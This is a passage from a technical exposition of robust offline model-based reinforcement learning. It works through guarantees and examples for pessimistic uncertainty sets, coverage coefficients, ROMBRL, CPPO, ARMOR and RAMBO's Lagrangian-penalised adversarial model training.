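3. The chosen policy has the best lower bound. Write $L(\pi)$ for the value of $\pi$ under the worst model in the set. Step 1 gives $V_T^{\hat\pi} \ge L(\hat\pi)$, and $L(\hat\pi) \ge L(\pi^\dagger)$ because $\hat\pi$ maximises $L$. Therefore
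$$V_T^{\pi^\dagger} - V_T^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; V_T^{\pi^\dagger} - L(\pi^\dagger).$$
4. The remaining gap is model error under the comparison policy. For any model $\hat T$ in the set,
$$V_T^{\pi^\dagger} - V_{\hat T}^{\pi^\dagger} \;\le\; \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi^\dagger}}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\hat T(\cdot\mid s,a),\,T(\cdot\mid s,a))\big],$$
where $d^{\pi^\dagger}$ is the distribution of pairs that $\pi^\dagger$ visits in the real environment, with later steps discounted. An average is never larger than the square root of the average square. The coverage coefficient converts that average square into one over $\rho$, which step 2 has already bounded.

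Step 3 relies on pessimism. The learned policy $\hat\pi$ may visit places with no data, where the models can be badly wrong, but this error does not appear in the bound because it can only have made $\hat\pi$ look worse than it is. For a planner that maximises value in the maximum-likelihood model, the bound must also include the model's error under the learned policy, which training has steered toward the model's mistakes.

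### What the coverage coefficient measures

The definition is

$$C(\pi^\dagger) = \sup_{\hat T \in \mathcal{M}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi^\dagger}}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\hat T(\cdot\mid s,a), T(\cdot\mid s,a))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \rho}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\hat T(\cdot\mid s,a), T(\cdot\mid s,a))^2\big]}.$$

The coefficient is the largest factor by which a candidate's average squared error can grow from the data to the pairs that the comparison policy visits. If the comparison policy recorded the data, the coefficient is 1.

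When the model is a table of probabilities, a candidate can be wrong at one pair and right everywhere else, so the coefficient is the largest ratio between how often the comparison policy visits a pair and how often the data contain it. A policy that spends 20% of its time at a pair that makes up 1% of the data has a coefficient of at least 20, which multiplies the bound by about 4.5. For a policy that always picks action C, which nobody ever tried, the coefficient is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

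A more restricted class can do better, because an error in one place then implies errors in others. In the one-dimensional problem from the first section, the recorded actions lay between −0.3 and 0.3. Suppose they are spread evenly over that range, and every candidate predicts the next state as a slope times the action, plus Gaussian noise of known size. The squared error from a wrong slope is then only about 33 times as large at action 1 as its average over the recorded actions. A policy that always picks 1 therefore has a coefficient of about 33, although no recorded action exceeds 0.3. Uehara and Sun prove a general version of this for models that are linear in known features of the state and action. Their theorem assumes realizability, so it does not apply if the real curve bends downward beyond 0.3, because no straight line represents that curve.

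When earlier guarantees assumed only a realizable class, they required the data to cover every policy, as RFQI's guarantee does. Here the data need to cover only the policy one wants to match, which Uehara and Sun call partial coverage. But the user can't calculate the coefficient from the dataset, because it depends on the real environment.

### The cost of a long horizon

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ also appears in Janner and colleagues' bound for full-length runs. A wrong transition can reduce total later reward by up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the policy can encounter such errors over an effective horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps.

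The inequality in step 4 can be nearly tight. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 at every step while it stays upright, and in the real environment it never falls. At $\gamma = 0.99$ its value is 100. A model that adds a 0.1% chance per step of falling permanently, with no reward afterward, lowers that value to 91. The total variation distance between the model and the real environment is 0.001 at every step, so the inequality allows a loss of up to 10, and the actual loss is 9.

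### How small must the radius be?

Chen and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for ROMBRL, their method for training a policy and an adversarial model together. Their set contains the models whose KL divergence from the maximum-likelihood model, $\mathrm{KL}(\hat T_{\text{MLE}}\,\|\,\hat T)$, averages at most $\xi$ on the data (they print the radius as ε). Their Theorem 3.1 assumes that this set contains the real environment with probability at least $1-\delta/2$. It then says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

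$$V_T^{\pi^\dagger} - V_T^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{C(\pi^\dagger)}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{4\xi + c\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal{M}_D|/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{\ln(2|\mathcal{M}_D|/\delta)}{n}\right)}.$$

The radius appears explicitly here, which makes the bound easy to test with numbers. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, no policy can earn more than 100, so a bound of 100 or more says nothing. Assume perfect coverage, $C = 1$, and ignore the sampling term (the part multiplied by $c$). The bound is then $10{,}000\sqrt{4\xi}$, which is below 100 only if

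$$\xi < 0.000025.$$

For a model that predicts one number with a Gaussian of fixed width, a divergence of this size corresponds to moving the centre by 0.7% of a standard deviation. A radius this small only makes the bound informative, and guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 would require a radius a hundred times smaller. Replacing $\mathrm{TV}^2 \le \mathrm{KL}$ in the proof with the sharper inequality from the previous section would double the permitted radius, but that would help little.

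The sampling term is also a problem. Even with $c$ and the logarithm set to 1, which favors the bound, a million transitions give $\sqrt{1/n} = 0.001$, and this term alone raises the bound to about 316. The same values give 10 in Uehara and Sun's bound.

The difference comes from how the two proofs use Bernstein's inequality, which is tighter for quantities with a small variance. Uehara and Sun show that the squared distances have a small variance when their average is small, whereas Chen and colleagues bound the variance by 1. As a result, halving the sampling part of ROMBRL's bound takes about 16 times as much data, compared with about four times as much for Uehara and Sun's bound.

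### Radii for tables and for Gaussian models

Theorem 3.1 assumes that the set contains the real environment. Chen and colleagues also give formulas for a radius that makes this true with high probability. For a table of probabilities, their Theorem 3.2 sets

$$\xi = \frac{m}{n}\,\ln\frac{2\,C_1 K\,(C_0 N_{\max}/K)^{K/2}\, m}{\delta},$$

where $m$ is the number of different state-action pairs in the data, $K$ is the number of possible outcomes of a transition, $N_{\max}$ is the number of records at the most frequent pair, $C_0 \approx 3.20$ and $C_1 \approx 2.93$. The formula requires $K$ to be at least 3 and at most $C_0 N_{sa}/e + 2$ at every recorded pair, where $N_{sa}$ is the number of records at that pair. For a pair with a single record this leaves only $K = 3$, though Chen and colleagues note that one can derive similar formulas for other ranges.

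In a fairly comfortable case, with 1,000 pairs, 1,000 records for each pair, 10 possible outcomes and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives a radius of about 0.043. This is 1,700 times the threshold of 0.000025 above. Reaching that threshold would take about 3.3 million records for each pair, or 3.3 billion in total.

For the usual Gaussian models, with dimensions that vary independently, Theorem 3.3 gives a radius of order

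$$\frac{m\,d^2}{n}\,\ln\frac{m\,d}{\delta},$$

where $d$ is the number of state dimensions. This holds in the limit as the number of records at every recorded pair goes to infinity.

The D4RL robot datasets are about as far from that limit as possible, since almost every pair occurs only once. The fraction $m/n$ therefore stays near 1, and the formula gives a radius that grows slowly as data accumulate. The proof also fails, because it assumes that the fitted Gaussian at each pair has the mean and variance of the outcomes recorded there. A single outcome has zero variance, and the KL divergence from a zero-variance distribution to any Gaussian with positive variance is infinite.

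A neural network doesn't fit each pair separately, so a realistic radius would have to account for its shared weights. Uehara and Sun's formula does this through $\ln|\mathcal{M}|$, but counting every possible setting of the weights makes the radius too large to be useful. A small network with 100,000 weights, each stored in 32 bits, has up to $2^{3{,}200{,}000}$ settings, whose logarithm is about 2.2 million. With a million transitions and constants of 1, the radius is 2.2. The average squared total variation distance can't exceed 1, so the set would contain every model the network can represent.

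Many of those settings make almost the same predictions, so a covering number, which counts only models that differ noticeably, would be smaller. Chen and colleagues derive one for tabular models and leave neural networks to future work. Even with a good count, the theory would still require that the network can represent the real environment and that training finds the maximum-likelihood model. Nobody can confirm either from a fixed dataset. In practice, the user chooses the radius, which ROMBRL takes as an input.

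### The dispute over the likelihood-ratio set

Uehara and Sun analyse two versions of their method, constrained pessimistic policy optimization (CPPO). CPPO-TV uses the total variation set and CPPO-LR uses the likelihood-ratio set, and their guarantees have the same form. Chen and colleagues state in a footnote that the analysis of CPPO-LR is incorrect, specifically Lemmas 6 and 7 in Appendix B.2. The footnote does not explain what is wrong. The lemma and appendix numbers match the January 2023 long version of Uehara and Sun's paper.

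Lemma 7 is the claim that, with high probability, no candidate fits the data much better than the real environment does, which places the real environment in the set. Lemma 6 is the claim that any candidate that fits the data nearly as well as the real environment is close to it in total variation. Uehara and Sun introduce both lemmas to prove Theorem 3, which covers infinite classes of models. The proof of Theorem 1, the guarantee for the total variation set, uses neither lemma. RAMBO starts from that set, so the dispute does not affect its theoretical basis.

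Theorem 2 covers CPPO-LR with a finite class, and one can prove it without the disputed lemmas. For any single candidate, consider its likelihood on the data divided by that of the real environment. The expected value of this ratio is at most 1, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds $|\mathcal{M}|/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta/|\mathcal{M}|$. Adding up over all candidates gives a total probability of at most $\delta$. The average log-likelihood of the real environment is therefore within $\ln(|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)/n$ of the best, which is the finite counterpart of Lemma 7. The same argument, applied to the square root of the ratio, gives the counterpart of Lemma 6:

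$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\hat T, T)^2\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_D\left[\ln\frac{T(s'\mid s,a)}{\hat T(s'\mid s,a)}\right] + \frac{2\ln(|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)}{n}.$$

From there the proof continues as for Theorem 1.

If the class is infinite, Uehara and Sun cover it with finitely many brackets and apply the inequalities to the brackets' upper functions. Each bracket consists of a lower and an upper function and contains the models that lie between them. The upper functions aren't quite probability distributions, because their total probability can exceed 1 by up to $1/n$. The proof of Lemma 7 accounts for this excess, but the proof of Lemma 6 applies a published argument about probability distributions to the upper functions without discussing it. This gap looks repairable, since the excess should add only a term of order $1/n$, but it may not be the error Chen and colleagues mean.

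So only Theorem 3 and the results that rely on it are in doubt. These include the CPPO-LR guarantee for linear mixture models, in which the transition probabilities are weighted sums of known functions. CPPO-TV is not an easy substitute for these models, because its guarantee for them requires every transition probability to stay above some fixed positive number.

### Measuring the worst case against a reference policy

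Many potential users already have a policy in operation, such as a hand-written driving rule, and their main concern is to avoid replacing it with something worse. The guarantees so far do not rule this out. Even if the current policy collected the data, so that its coefficient is 1, the bound allows the new policy to be somewhat worse. If the data don't cover the current policy, there may be no bound.

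Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, address this with a method called ARMOR. They take a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and maximise the worst-case difference from it:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\hat T\in\mathcal{M}_\alpha}\Big(V_{\hat T}^{\pi} - V_{\hat T}^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big).$$

The set $\mathcal{M}_\alpha$ contains every model whose fitting loss is within $\alpha$ of the lowest achievable. This loss is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded next states plus a scaled squared error in the rewards, summed over the dataset. A larger $\alpha$ includes more models and makes planning more conservative.

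If the uncertainty set contains the real environment, the worst-case policy $\hat\pi$ is no worse than the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This policy maximizes the worst-case difference in performance from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the models in the set. Choosing $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ itself would make the difference 0 in every model, so the maximum is at least 0. The difference in the real environment is at least as large as the worst-case difference, so it is also at least 0. This proof requires no assumption about coverage.

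An example from Bhardwaj and colleagues shows how this changes the decision. An agent starts in the middle of a row of five cells. The left end gives a reward of 0.1 and the right end gives a reward of 1, but the recorded policy always went left. The reference policy always goes right. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the agent collects the reward once and the data allow only two models, one in which the right end gives a reward of 1 and one in which it gives nothing.

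| Policy | Right end pays 1 | Right end pays 0 | Worst value | Worst difference from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Go right (reference) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary maximin planning chooses left because the reward of 0.1 is certain. ARMOR chooses right because going left could leave it 0.9 behind the reference. If the right end gives a reward of 0, ARMOR gets 0 instead of 0.1. It still matches the reference, which is all that ARMOR guarantees, so a bad reference that the data don't cover can lead to a worse result than ordinary maximin planning.

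### Which settings are safe, and which are good

A value of $\alpha$ is admissible if it makes the set large enough to contain the real environment. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, any $\alpha \ge c\ln(|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)$ is enough. They assume that the model class contains the real environment, that the policy class contains the reference policy, and that the user can query the reference in any state. The threshold doesn't depend on the amount of data, because the loss is summed over the dataset, not averaged. There is also no upper limit on $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is very large, the planner may find no policy that beats the reference under every model, but it can then return the reference.

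A user who is unsure of the threshold can therefore err on the high side without losing the guarantee. Below the threshold, the real environment may fall outside the set, and the guarantee no longer holds. The threshold is still hard to calculate for a neural network, because it again contains an unspecified constant and $\ln|\mathcal{M}|$, which requires counting the network's models.

Competing with the best policy that the data cover is harder. For a comparison policy $\pi^\dagger$, the definition of $\hat\pi$ gives

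$$V_T^{\pi^\dagger} - V_T^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; \max_{\hat T\in\mathcal{M}_\alpha}\Big[\big(V_T^{\pi^\dagger} - V_{\hat T}^{\pi^\dagger}\big) + \big(V_{\hat T}^{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - V_T^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big)\Big].$$

The bracket contains the model's error under the comparison policy and its error under the reference policy. Both can grow with $\alpha$, because a larger set includes models further from the real environment. By the likelihood inequality above, the average squared distance on the data is at most of order $\alpha/n$ for any admissible $\alpha$, so setting $\alpha$ to 100 times the threshold can make the bound on the root-mean-square distance about ten times as large. The planner stays safe but may miss large improvements.

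Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore state their second guarantee only for $\alpha$ equal to $c\ln(|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)$, the lower end of the admissible range. The loss against $\pi^\dagger$ is then at most of order

$$\Big(\sqrt{C(\pi^\dagger)} + \sqrt{C(\pi_{\text{ref}})}\Big)\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value and the coverage coefficients now include errors in the reward. This bound depends on the data covering the reference policy as well. If the reference is the policy that recorded the data, its coefficient is 1 and the result is almost the same as Uehara and Sun's. A user with no reference policy can get close to this case by training one to imitate the recorded actions.

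The deep-learning version of ARMOR replaces the constraint on the model with a weighted penalty, so the user sets weights instead of $\alpha$. Bhardwaj and colleagues report that on D4RL tasks, over a broad range of settings, this version improved on a reference policy trained to imitate expert data. But the proofs apply to the exact constrained problem and don't establish which weights are admissible.

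## How does a Lagrangian turn the uncertainty set into a training loss?

The guarantees in the previous section hold for a planner that solves the constrained problem exactly. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to lower a single number, the loss. If that number were only the policy's value, gradient descent would soon carry the model out of the uncertainty set, so the constraint has to enter the loss somehow. For a fixed policy $\pi$ and a model $\hat T_\phi$ with parameters $\phi$, Rigter and colleagues start from

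$$\min_\phi V_\phi^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{TV}(\hat T_{\text{MLE}}(\cdot\mid s,a),\, \hat T_\phi(\cdot\mid s,a))^2\big] \le \xi,$$

where $V_\phi^\pi$ is the policy's value in the model. What RAMBO minimises in practice is

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = w\,V_\phi^\pi - \mathbb{E}_D\big[\log \hat T_\phi(s', r\mid s,a)\big].$$

The first term pushes the policy's value down, and the second is the ordinary maximum-likelihood loss. A Lagrangian connects the two formulas, but RAMBO also makes five other changes, which determine what the weight $w$ controls.

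### The multiplier as a price

The method of Lagrange multipliers moves the constraint into the objective and charges for violating it:

$$L(\phi,\lambda) = V_\phi^\pi + \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{TV}(\hat T_{\text{MLE}}, \hat T_\phi)^2\big] - \xi\Big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

Suppose a second player sees the model and then picks $\lambda$ to make $L$ as large as possible. If the model is outside the set, the bracket is positive and the player can make the charge infinite. If the model is inside, the bracket is zero or negative, so the player picks $\lambda = 0$ and only the value remains. Minimising over models against this player is therefore the same as the constrained problem. The relaxation reverses the order, so that $\lambda$ comes first and the model responds:

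$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\,\min_\phi\, L(\phi,\lambda).$$

For any given $\lambda$, the inner problem has no constraint and gradient descent can work on it.

When the relaxation is exact, the best $\lambda$ is the rate at which the worst-case value falls as the radius grows. Take action A from the earlier example, which succeeded 60 times in 100 and has a worst case of $0.6 - \sqrt{1.03\,\xi}$. At a radius of 0.01, the slope of this expression is about −5.07, so the best $\lambda$ is about 5.07. An unconstrained adversary with a penalty of 5.07 per unit of squared distance picks the same success rate, 0.50, as an adversary limited to a radius of 0.01. At a radius of 0.0001, the best $\lambda$ is ten times as high, because the first small departures from the data lower the value most per unit of squared distance. For a policy that picks action C, which was never tried, the best $\lambda$ is 0,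 because the adversary can set C's success rate to 0 without adding to the squared distance.

### When the relaxation is exact

Reversing the order can lower the answer but cannot raise it, so the relaxed value is still a lower bound on the worst case, though it may be too low.

If the run ends after one step, there is no gap. The value is then an average of outcomes weighted by their probabilities, so it is linear in the model. Squared total variation and KL divergence are both convex, so the average of two models in the set is also in the set. With a linear objective and a convex set, the two orders give the same answer as long as some model lies strictly inside the set (Slater's condition). The maximum-likelihood model is at distance 0, so it lies strictly inside the set for any positive radius.

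Over several steps the value multiplies probabilities together, and it is no longer convex in the model. Consider a robot that may slip at each of three steps. It falls only if it slips all three times, and at the end it receives 1 if it has not fallen. The data cover its three states (no slips so far, one slip, two slips) equally often and contain no slip at all. If the adversary sets the slip rate to $q$ in every state, which is its most efficient choice, the average squared distance is $q^2$ and the value is $1-q^3$. With a radius of 0.25 the worst model has $q = 0.5$ and a value of 0.875. The relaxation instead minimises

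$$1 - q^3 + \lambda\,(q^2 - 0.25).$$

For any $\lambda$ above 1 the minimum is at $q = 0$, and for any $\lambda$ below 1 it is at $q = 1$. No value of $\lambda$ makes the adversary choose $q = 0.5$. The relaxation does best at $\lambda = 1$, where it gives 0.75. This is the value if the adversary could choose its model at random, with perfect footing three times in four and certain slipping otherwise, and had to respect the budget only on average.

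Results are more encouraging in constrained reinforcement learning, where an agent maximises one expected sum of rewards while keeping others above a threshold, for example crossing a maze without hitting the walls too often. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) describes Lagrangian relaxations as approximate in general, but proves that there is no gap for constraints of this kind if rewards are bounded and Slater's condition holds. The problem becomes linear when a policy is described by how often it visits each state-action pair. The paper also shows that, under a similar condition, replacing arbitrary policies with a sufficiently flexible neural network adds only a small error.

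Chen and colleagues point out that the adversary's task looks like such a problem with the roles swapped, since the model acts as the "policy" and the policy as its environment. They cite a result of this type to support ROMBRL, which adjusts $\lambda$ during training. But the analogy is imperfect, because ROMBRL averages its constraint over a fixed dataset, whereas the theorem needs a constraint on what the adversary's own choices accumulate along the run. This difference matters in the slipping robot example, where even with ROMBRL's KL constraint, no value of $\lambda$ leads to a slip rate between 0 and about 0.85.

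All of this concerns the model's probabilities, but a neural network's loss isn't convex in its weights, even for a single step. Gradient descent may therefore also fail to find the minimum that the theory assumes it finds.

### From the Lagrangian to RAMBO's loss

**Fixing the multiplier.** The relaxation requires finding the best $\lambda$, which an algorithm can search for by raising $\lambda$ while the model is outside the uncertainty set and lowering it while the model is inside. Rigter and colleagues instead keep $\lambda$ constant and report that this works well with minimal tuning. This avoids adding a third learning process to those for the policy and the model, but the weight on the constraint no longer increases when the model leaves the set.

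**Moving the weight.** Dividing the objective by $\lambda$ puts the constant in front of the value, where it becomes $w = 1/\lambda$:

$$\min_\phi \Big( w\,V_\phi^\pi + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{TV}(\hat T_{\text{MLE}}, \hat T_\phi)^2\big]\Big).$$

The minimiser stays the same. Rigter and colleagues make this change so that the learning rate is easier to tune. At their usual weight of 0.0003, $\lambda$ would be about 3,300, and the original form would multiply the gradient of the data term by that number. The benefit may be small in practice, because they train the model with Adam, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running measure of its size and so cancels most of a constant factor. A more useful consequence is that setting $w = 0$ gives ordinary maximum-likelihood training, which would require an infinite $\lambda$ in the original form.

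**Replacing total variation with likelihood.** The log-likelihood is the easier of the two to compute. For a table of frequencies,

$$-\mathbb{E}_D\big[\log \hat T_\phi\big] = \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{KL}(\hat T_{\text{MLE}} \,\|\, \hat T_\phi)\big] + \text{constant},$$

so RAMBO's loss is the penalised version of the likelihood-ratio set of Uehara and Sun, although Rigter and colleagues quote the guarantee for the total variation set. For a finite class of models the two guarantees have the same form, so little is lost there.

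The likelihood also gives a better gradient than total variation, which barely changes once two narrow distributions stop overlapping and so would hardly correct a model that has moved far from the data. The gradient of the log-likelihood grows with that distance. However, $\hat T_{\text{MLE}}$ no longer appears in the formula. The penalty compares the model with single recorded outcomes, which a flexible network can overfit, rather than with the predictions of a model that did well on held-out data. ROMBRL keeps the fitted model as its reference and samples next states from it at the recorded state-action pairs.

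With $\lambda$ fixed, the term $-\lambda\xi$, where $\xi$ is the radius of the uncertainty set, is constant and can be dropped from the loss. The user then doesn't have to choose a radius, which the theory could not supply for neural networks anyway. But the user no longer knows for which uncertainty set the trained model is the worst case, or whether such a set exists. The user can estimate the implied radius after training by comparing the average log-likelihood of the recorded transitions under the fitted model and under the adversarial one.

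**Normalising the advantages.** To compute the gradient of the value term, RAMBO samples transitions from the model and makes each one more or less probable according to its advantage,

$$r + \gamma V_\phi^\pi(s') - Q_\phi^\pi(s,a),$$

which measures how much better the sampled outcome is than the average outcome of that action. The critic supplies the values. Before using the advantages, RAMBO subtracts their mean over the minibatch (the small sample of transitions that goes into one update) and divides by their standard deviation. It also rescales each state dimension in the dataset to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Rigter and colleagues do this because the sizes of states and rewards vary between tasks, and they want one weight to suit several of them. After this step, however, $w$ is no longer a price in units of reward.

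### The full algorithm

RAMBO first trains seven networks by maximum likelihood and keeps the five with the lowest error on 1,000 held-out transitions. Each has four layers of 200 units. On the robot tasks the policy starts as an imitation of the recorded actions, and on AntMaze it starts at random. RAMBO then repeats three steps for 2,000 iterations:

1. Simulate $k$-step runs from recorded states, as MBPO does, choosing one of the five networks at random for each run. (For most AntMaze datasets, random actions replace the policy's here.) Store the simulated transitions and discard those from older iterations.
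2. Make 1,000 updates to the policy and the critic, each on a mixed batch of 256 transitions. The algorithm for this is soft actor-critic, which also rewards the policy for staying somewhat random.
3. Make 1,000 updates to the model. Each uses 256 recorded transitions for the likelihood term and 256 fresh ones, simulated with the current policy and model, for the value term.

All five networks receive the adversarial updates. A complete run takes 24 to 30 hours on half of an Nvidia T4 graphics card.

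Step 3 moves the model toward a solution of the inner problem with 1,000 small updates, but does not reach one. The model used to train the policy therefore depends on the learning rate and the number of updates as well as on $w$.

Rigter and colleagues tried only three settings per dataset: $w = 0.0003$ with $k = 2$ or $k = 5$, and $w = 0$ with $k = 5$. They included 0 because it worked well on some datasets. They kept the weight far below 1 so that the likelihood term would dominate wherever there are data. In the one-dimensional example from the first section, they used a weight of 0.03, a hundred times as large as 0.0003.

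### One weight, many radii

What a fixed weight does to the radius is easiest to see without normalisation. Suppose an action succeeds with a fitted probability of 0.8, and success is worth $\Delta$ more than failure. The adversary chooses a success probability $q$ to minimise

$$w\,\Delta\,q + \mathrm{KL}(0.8\,\|\,q), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(0.8\,\|\,q) = 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{q} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{1-q}.$$

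Setting the derivative to zero and writing $c = w\Delta$ gives

$$q = \frac{(1+c) - \sqrt{(1+c)^2 - 3.2\,c}}{2c}.$$

The divergence at this $q$ is the implied radius, the radius at which a constrained adversary would have picked the same model. The last column of the table gives the multiplier that would keep the implied radius at 0.135.

| Value gap $\Delta$ | $q$ at $w = 0.1$ | Implied radius | $\lambda$ for a radius of 0.135 |
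|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.783 | 0.0009 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.553 | 0.135 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.078 | 1.55 | 100 |

With a weight of 0.1 ($\lambda = 10$), the adversary barely changes the model when the gap is 1. When the gap is 100, it turns a mostly reliable action into one that almost always fails. The implied radius grows about 1,800-fold between these two cases. For small shifts, the radius is roughly $0.08\,(w\Delta)^2$, so doubling the values quadruples it.

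Gaps of such different sizes can occur in a single training run. A critic usually starts with estimates near 0, and with a reward of 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$ the true values can reach 100. A fixed weight may therefore have almost no effect early on and a severe effect later. A self-adjusting multiplier would follow the last column and keep $q$ at 0.553 throughout.

### How far normalisation helps

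In this example, normalisation removes the problem. The standard deviation of the advantages is $\Delta\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, so dividing by it cancels $\Delta$. The model comes to rest where

$$0.8 - q = w\sqrt{q(1-q)}.$$

With $w = 0.1$, that gives $q = 0.757$ and an implied radius of 0.005 for all three gaps.

A real minibatch mixes transitions from many state-action pairs, and normalisation divides all their gaps by the same number. If half the transitions come from a pair with a gap of 1 and half from one with a gap of 10, the normalised gaps are initially about 0.35 and 3.5, so the second pair still receives ten times the pressure of the first. Normalisation corrects the overall scale of the critic's values but leaves the relative differences between state-action pairs.

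Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation also keeps the pressure from fading. If every outcome in a minibatch is about equally good, the advantages may be little more than critic errors, and dividing by their small standard deviation makes those errors as influential as real differences.

When all pairs in the batch are alike and $w$ is small, the implied radius is about $w^2/2$, or $4.5 \times 10^{-8}$ at RAMBO's usual weight. If the value rises in proportion to the next state, the adversary moves the mean of a Gaussian prediction by 0.03% of its standard deviation. Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), who introduced ROMI in *Model-Based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, object that such a small weight minimises the effect of the adversarial term. This arithmetic supports their objection for pairs that the data cover well.

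### Where there are no data

The value term weights each pair by how often the policy visits it in simulation, while the likelihood term weights it by how often it appears in the data. If the policy visits a pair 1,000 times as often as the data do, the effective weight on that pair is $1{,}000\,w$. The same mismatch makes the coverage coefficient large.

At a pair with no data, the likelihood term is absent. For action C, with a gap of 1, the loss is $w\,p_C$, which is minimised at $p_C = 0$ whether $w$ is 0.1 or 0.0000001. The weight only sets how fast the model gets there. Suppose plain gradient descent adjusts the log-odds of success, $\ln(p_C/(1-p_C))$, with a learning rate of 0.1. Lowering $p_C$ from 0.5 to 0.01 takes about 10,800 steps at $w = 0.1$ and 108,000 at $w = 0.01$. If both runs stopped after 10,800 steps, the smaller weight would seem milder only because its run had not had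 enough time. With Adam, if a parameter affected only C, even the speed would hardly depend on $w$, because the optimiser would cancel this constant factor in the gradient.

Rigter and colleagues' observations fit this account. They explain that too small a weight has no effect because the model "is updated too slowly", and that too large a weight can make training unstable and drive the critic's values extremely low. Their plots of the critic in a one-step problem with four narrow bands of recorded actions show that the values of unrecorded actions were still too high after 5 iterations but had come down after 50. Rigter and colleagues see an advantage in this delay. COMBO, which is pessimistic from the start, sometimes left the policy stuck at an inferior band because the values of the actions in between were so low. Over 20 training runs, RAMBO's average reward was 1.49 and COMBO's was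 1.41, while the best band has an average reward of 1.5. If pessimism develops gradually, though, its strength depends on the length of training as well as the weight.

In a table of success rates, the drift stops at 0 because a rate can't be negative. RAMBO's networks, however, predict the reward as a Gaussian whose mean has no lower limit, so the value may have no minimum outside the data. Qiao and colleagues attribute RAMBO's excessive pessimism to the arbitrarily low estimates that can result when the adversary minimises the value there.

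Shared parameters are what can hold the model back. Return to the straight-line model from the previous section, in which the next state is a slope times the action plus noise, and the recorded actions spread evenly between −0.3 and 0.3. Let the noise have variance 1 and let the value equal the predicted next state. If the policy picks action 1, the adversary minimises

$$w\,\theta + \frac{0.03}{2}\,(\theta - \hat\theta)^2,$$

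where $\hat\theta$ is the fitted slope and 0.03 is the average squared recorded action. The minimum lies at $\theta = \hat\theta - 33w$. The prediction for action 1 falls by 3.3 at a weight of 0.1 and by 0.33 at a weight of 0.01, and it then stays there, although there are no data at action 1. Lowering the prediction at 1 requires changing the slope, which spoils the fit between −0.3 and 0.3.

A neural network falls somewhere between the table and the line. Near the data, its predictions are tied to recorded ones, and the weight $w$ influences where they end up. Far from the data, this tie may be weak, and the weight then mainly affects how fast the predictions move. We cannot tell from $w$ which case applies at a given pair.

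### Is a fixed price a mistake?

A constraint sets the same radius for every policy, and the Lagrange multiplier varies between policies. Fixing the multiplier as a weight instead gives each policy its own effective radius, which can change which policy looks best. As an example, we use the earlier actions A (60 successes in 100) and B (3 in 3), and penalize the adversary's loss of likelihood with a weight of 0.2.

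| Action | Success rate at $w = 0.2$ | Implied radius | Success rate at radius 0.005 | Success rate at radius 0.056 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.005 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.056 | 0.84 | 0.15 |

The same weight gives the adversary a radius eleven times as large against B as against A. A constrained planner would choose B if it used A's radius for both actions, and A if it used B's. With the fixed weight, the planner chooses A, but it compares the two actions over different sets of models, so the result is not the worst case over any single set.

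One reply is that the penalised problem is a sensible objective in its own right. The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who study decisions under doubt about one's model, distinguish constraint preferences from multiplier preferences. Someone with constraint preferences judges a plan by its worst result over all models within a fixed KL divergence of a reference model. Someone with multiplier preferences allows every model but adds a charge of $\lambda$ times its divergence from the reference $\hat T$:

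$$\min_p \Big(\mathbb{E}_{p}[V] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat T)\Big) = -\lambda \ln \mathbb{E}_{\hat T}\big[e^{-V/\lambda}\big].$$

The right-hand side is the sure amount that a person with exponential utility, a standard model of risk aversion, would accept in place of a gamble. With a success probability of 0.8 and $\lambda = 10$, a prize of 1 is worth 0.79, a prize of 10 is worth 7.0, and a prize of 100 is worth only 16. On this view, it is reasonable for the implied radius to grow with the stakes, because the agent worries more about errors in its model when more depends on them. For a single policy in a convex problem, any binding radius has a matching multiplier that gives the same worst model, but the two kinds of preference can rank policies differently.

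The proof from the previous section also carries over to a fixed weight. Let $a = \sqrt{C(\pi^\dagger)}/(1-\gamma)^2$, and suppose the real environment lies within $\xi$ of the fitted model in average squared total variation. Ignoring the difference between the dataset and the distribution it came from, the policy that maximises the penalised worst case loses at most

$$a\sqrt{\xi} + \frac{a^2 w}{4} + \frac{\xi}{w}$$

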